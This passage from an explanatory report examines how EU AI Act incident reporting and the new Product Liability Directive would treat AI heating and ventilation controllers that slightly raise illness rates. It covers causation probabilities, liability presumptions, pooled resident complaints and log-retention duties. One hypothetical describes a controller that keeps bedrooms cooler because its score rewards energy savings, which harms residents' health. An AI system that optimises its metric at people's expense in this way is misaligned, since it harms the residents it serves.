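Under EU law, an AI system in a building can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that an outside body has to assess, such as a gas boiler. It can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, which probably covers a district heating network but not a single building's boiler.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* clarified the term "safety component" in July 2026. Software is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience, but it is one if its failure or malfunction would endanger health. BCOOLER, which was built to save energy in cooling plants, would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

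Heating software is harder to classify, because a failure in winter could leave someone in a freezing flat. But even a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to one of the listed products or supply networks. An outside check for radio interference does not by itself make a wireless thermostat high-risk. The amendment also moved machinery, which includes many commercial chillers and air-handling units, out of the Act's direct rules and into separate machinery law. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has drafted guidelines on classification, which may settle some borderline cases. For now, most controllers sold to save energy are probably not subject to the duties described next.

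### Monitoring and reporting duties

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to monitor the system after release to check that it still complies with the Act. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024). A provider could include illness rates in its monitoring plan, but the article does not specifically require this.

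Article 73 of the AI Act covers serious incidents. The amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

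The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) gives the outer limit as 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is ten days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

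| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, formally including Articles 72 and 73 |
| 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for safety components of regulated products |

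Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so in practice the two duties probably start on the later dates. Systems on the market before then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendment does not specify whether daily retraining counts as a significant design change.

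### Would a 10% rise trigger a report?

Suppose a high-risk heating controller runs in a million homes and raises hospital admissions for pneumonia from 1,000 to 1,100 a year. Pneumonia that puts someone in hospital is probably serious harm to health, but the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires an incident or malfunction. The examples in the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. A controller that keeps bedrooms a degree cooler because its score rewards energy savings may show none of these, since it is working as its developers intended.

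A causal link is also hard to show. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft starts the deadlines once the provider establishes a link or sees a reasonable likelihood of one, and the first report may be incomplete. The chance that the controller caused any one patient's pneumonia is only about 9%, as calculated below, which few people would call a reasonable likelihood.

Across all 1,100 patients, a good comparison could make it very likely that the controller caused about 100 of the admissions. But it is unclear whether harm to 100 unidentified patients counts as a serious incident. The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents* lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. That aim favours reporting, but a provider could reply that nothing malfunctioned and that it can't name anyone its system harmed.

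Any report would come late, because the sequential test described earlier takes about seven and a half months on average to detect a 10% excess in a million homes, given a known base rate. The reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of the harm, so a provider that never compares illness rates may never have anything to report. The Commission could reduce this problem by recommending such comparisons in its guidance on monitoring plans.

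The trend reporting rule in EU medical device law is more suitable. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in certain incidents even if no single incident is serious. A similar rule for building controllers would make the 10% rise itself reportable.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products first put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to cover products from before that date, so neither law covered a product first sold on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December", but the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, still gives the old date.

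Software is a product under the new directive, even when it is connected to a building. The directive also covers digital services that a product needs to function, such as a cloud service that sends setpoints to a thermostat. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect came from software updates within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety.

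A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. If a trial showed 10% more illness under an AI controller than under an ordinary one, the company could therefore argue that both were acceptable, even though its own was less healthy. Evidence that the controller had broken a mandatory ventilation rule would help a claimant much more.

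Claimants can ask for the company's evidence once they have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product is defective. Disclosure covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so a claimant cannot obtain airflow logs that the company never kept.

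Courts also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. Once a defect is established, they presume that it caused any injury typical of that defect. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both when the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

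### Twenty-five years for a slow injury

Victims must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. If someone could not sue in that time because the injury was slow to appear, the period is 25 years.

The 25-year period begins when the controller goes on the market, not when a resident is first exposed. Suppose a controller goes on sale in 2027 and raises radon in homes from then on. In the radon model described earlier, extra cancers are rare before 2037 and the yearly loss of life peaks around 2067, but the right to compensation expires in 2052. A substantial modification of the product starts a new period, and some software updates might count as one.

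A company can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was too limited to reveal the defect, although member states may restrict or remove this defence. The defence would probably protect a company whose fan schedule let an unsuspected vapour build up. It seems weaker for a company that could have found an excess of a known illness by comparing its own homes. The court also considers knowledge gained while the company still controls the product, for example through software updates.

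### One case in eleven

If the rate ratio is R, then for every R cases that occur under the controller, one would have occurred anyway. The probability that the controller caused a given case is therefore

(R − 1) / R.

For a rate ratio of 1.1, this probability is 0.1 / 1.1, or 9.1%. A court that requires claimants to show that causation is more likely than not would reject all 1,100 pneumonia claims, even though the controller caused 100 of the illnesses. Many courts in continental Europe require still stronger proof. The probability passes 50% only when the rate ratio exceeds 2, and several harms described in earlier sections have lower ratios.

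| Harm | Rate ratio or relative risk | Chance that a given case was caused by it |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer after a rise in radon from 20 to 32 Bq/m³ | 1.02 | 2% |
| Illness under the controller in the example | 1.1 | 9% |
| Seizures after the combined childhood vaccine | 1.98 | Just under 50% |
| Deaths on flecainide or encainide | 2.5 | 60% |
| Cholera in houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall | 13 | 92% |

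The 9% figure holds only if the rate ratio is accurate and is due to the controller rather than to older or poorer residents. If the ratio's confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 1.18, the probability could range from 2% to 15%.

The calculation also treats everyone as equally affected. In the earlier example of frail residents, the controller doubled the risk in 1% of homes and changed nothing elsewhere. The probability that the controller caused the harm is then 50% for a frail victim and zero for everyone else. If the controller tripled the risk in those homes, the probability for frail victims would rise to 67%, and they could meet the standard, provided someone had studied their homes separately.

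Finally, the formula assumes that the controller never prevents an illness. If it causes 300 cases of pneumonia and prevents 200 others, the total still rises from 1,000 to 1,100, but the controller caused 27% of the cases. The controller could also bring forward heart attacks that would have happened later, which might affect many patients without changing the yearly total much. Comparing totals cannot distinguish these possibilities, so 9% is the lowest probability consistent with an accurate rate ratio of 1.1.

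Evidence about one home or one patient can greatly raise the probability that a building fault caused an illness. Examples include a genetic match between a patient's bacteria and a cooling tower's, or a very high radon reading. If a faulty update exposed someone to radon at 1,000 Bq/m³ instead of 20 for decades, and that person developed lung cancer, the European estimate of 16% more lung cancer per 100 Bq/m³ implies a probability of about 60% that the fault caused it. The low end of that estimate's confidence interval implies only 33%.

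### Presumptions, group claims and regulators

A court can use a presumption of causation to decide a claim without knowing whether the patient is one of the 100 people the controller harmed. If each pneumonia costs the patient €20,000, the controller did €2 million of damage. The company pays nothing if every claim fails, but it pays €22 million if a court finds the controller defective, presumes causation for every patient and rejects the company's rebuttal. The company would probably argue in rebuttal that ten patients in eleven would have fallen ill anyway, and the directive does not specify whether that is enough.

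If the company paid every patient 9.1% of the loss, or about €1,800, it would pay for the damage it did. But the 100 people it harmed would receive far too little, and the other 1,000 would receive money for illnesses it did not cause. The directive has no rule for dividing compensation this way.

The directive allows someone to bring claims on behalf of several injured people, if EU or national law permits it. A group can share the cost of experts and lawyers, which makes a statistical study affordable. But if 1,100 claims are combined, the probability that the controller caused any particular case is still no higher than 9%. Health insurers that take over their patients' claims face the same obstacle. An insurer that had paid to treat 500 of the patients could expect the controller to have caused about 45 of those cases, yet it might lose all 500 claims.

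Regulators can set a minimum airflow, check the logs and fine a company that breaks the rule without having to show that anyone fell ill. A mandatory minimum meant to prevent respiratory illness would also help claimants, because breaking it creates a presumption that the product is defective. But regulators still need evidence from many buildings to set a sensible minimum.

### Complaints combined into a signal

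Residents' reports are one possible source of evidence. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose systems that collect people's reports about an AI product, analyse them together as they arrive, and act when a pattern appears. Many similar reports can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, even though one report alone may mean little.

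Dai and colleagues' main model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of the pooled reports indicated that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing those complaints together.

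A reporting system for buildings could ask residents for the date, address and problem, then add the software version and recent settings from the company's logs. Suppose 60 of 1,000 reports from homes with an AI controller mention headaches on waking, compared with 20 of 1,000 from other homes. That difference is far larger than chance would normally produce, and investigators could check whether the software had cut bedroom ventilation at night. Comparing shares of reports also avoids a false signal if residents with the AI controller complain more about everything.

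Such a system would be poor at measuring a 10% excess of a common illness, because few people with pneumonia would suspect their thermostat. If one in twenty reported it, the study would need twenty times as much exposure time, or 33 million home-years per arm at a base rate of 1 per 1,000. A news story that doubled reports for one month would raise the year's total by 8%, almost as much as the excess being measured.

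Dai and colleagues call this kind of data one-sided because people report problems. Nobody reports an infection that better ventilation prevented. People may also submit false reports to manipulate the result, and some groups report more readily than others. Residents with dementia, for whom the controller is most dangerous, may never file a report. The researchers suggest building assumptions about reporting rates into the statistics or checking a sample of reports, but neither would make pooled complaints precise enough to detect a small excess of harm.

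Who runs the system also matters. The vendor has the logs and can withdraw a bad update quickly, but it can also ignore or conceal the results. An independent group has less information and may run out of money. A housing association that uses the software could be a good compromise, since it knows its buildings and can put pressure on the vendor.

### Requiring companies to share data

Without a legal duty, a vendor has a reason not to link its controller settings to hospitals' illness records, because if a study finds excess illness, claimants may be able to obtain the results through disclosure. A competitor that never ran a study would have no such results to disclose. Requiring every large vendor to keep logs and take part in health studies would remove that advantage. US regulators already require companies to report driverless-car crashes. A comparable rule for buildings would also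 need to cover home-years, the total number of years that homes spend under AI control, so that researchers could calculate rates.

Storing the logs would be cheap. Ten readings every five minutes come to about 4 megabytes per home per year, so 25 years of logs for a million homes would fit on fewer than ten large hard drives. Staff, security and matching addresses to medical records would cost more.

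The privacy objection is more serious. Detailed heating logs reveal residents' daily routines, and keeping them for 25 years would give thieves and insurers a long time to obtain them. Monthly averages would reveal much less and be enough to study radon, but could hide a single night when the heating failed. As suggested earlier for thermostats, a health agency could match the addresses with hospital records and return only totals.

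Such a study would need a clear legal basis. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets companies use sensitive data, such as health records, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias in AI systems. They may not share those data with anyone else and must delete them once they have corrected the bias, so the provision would not support a shared, long-term health study.

Legislators are also wary of adding costs. They postponed the high-risk rules partly because companies found the burden heavier than expected. A duty that applied only to vendors with more than 100,000 homes would spare small firms. But a vendor of that size would need many years to detect a small excess on its own, so authorities would have to combine data from several vendors. This helps only if the vendors' controllers affect health in similar ways.
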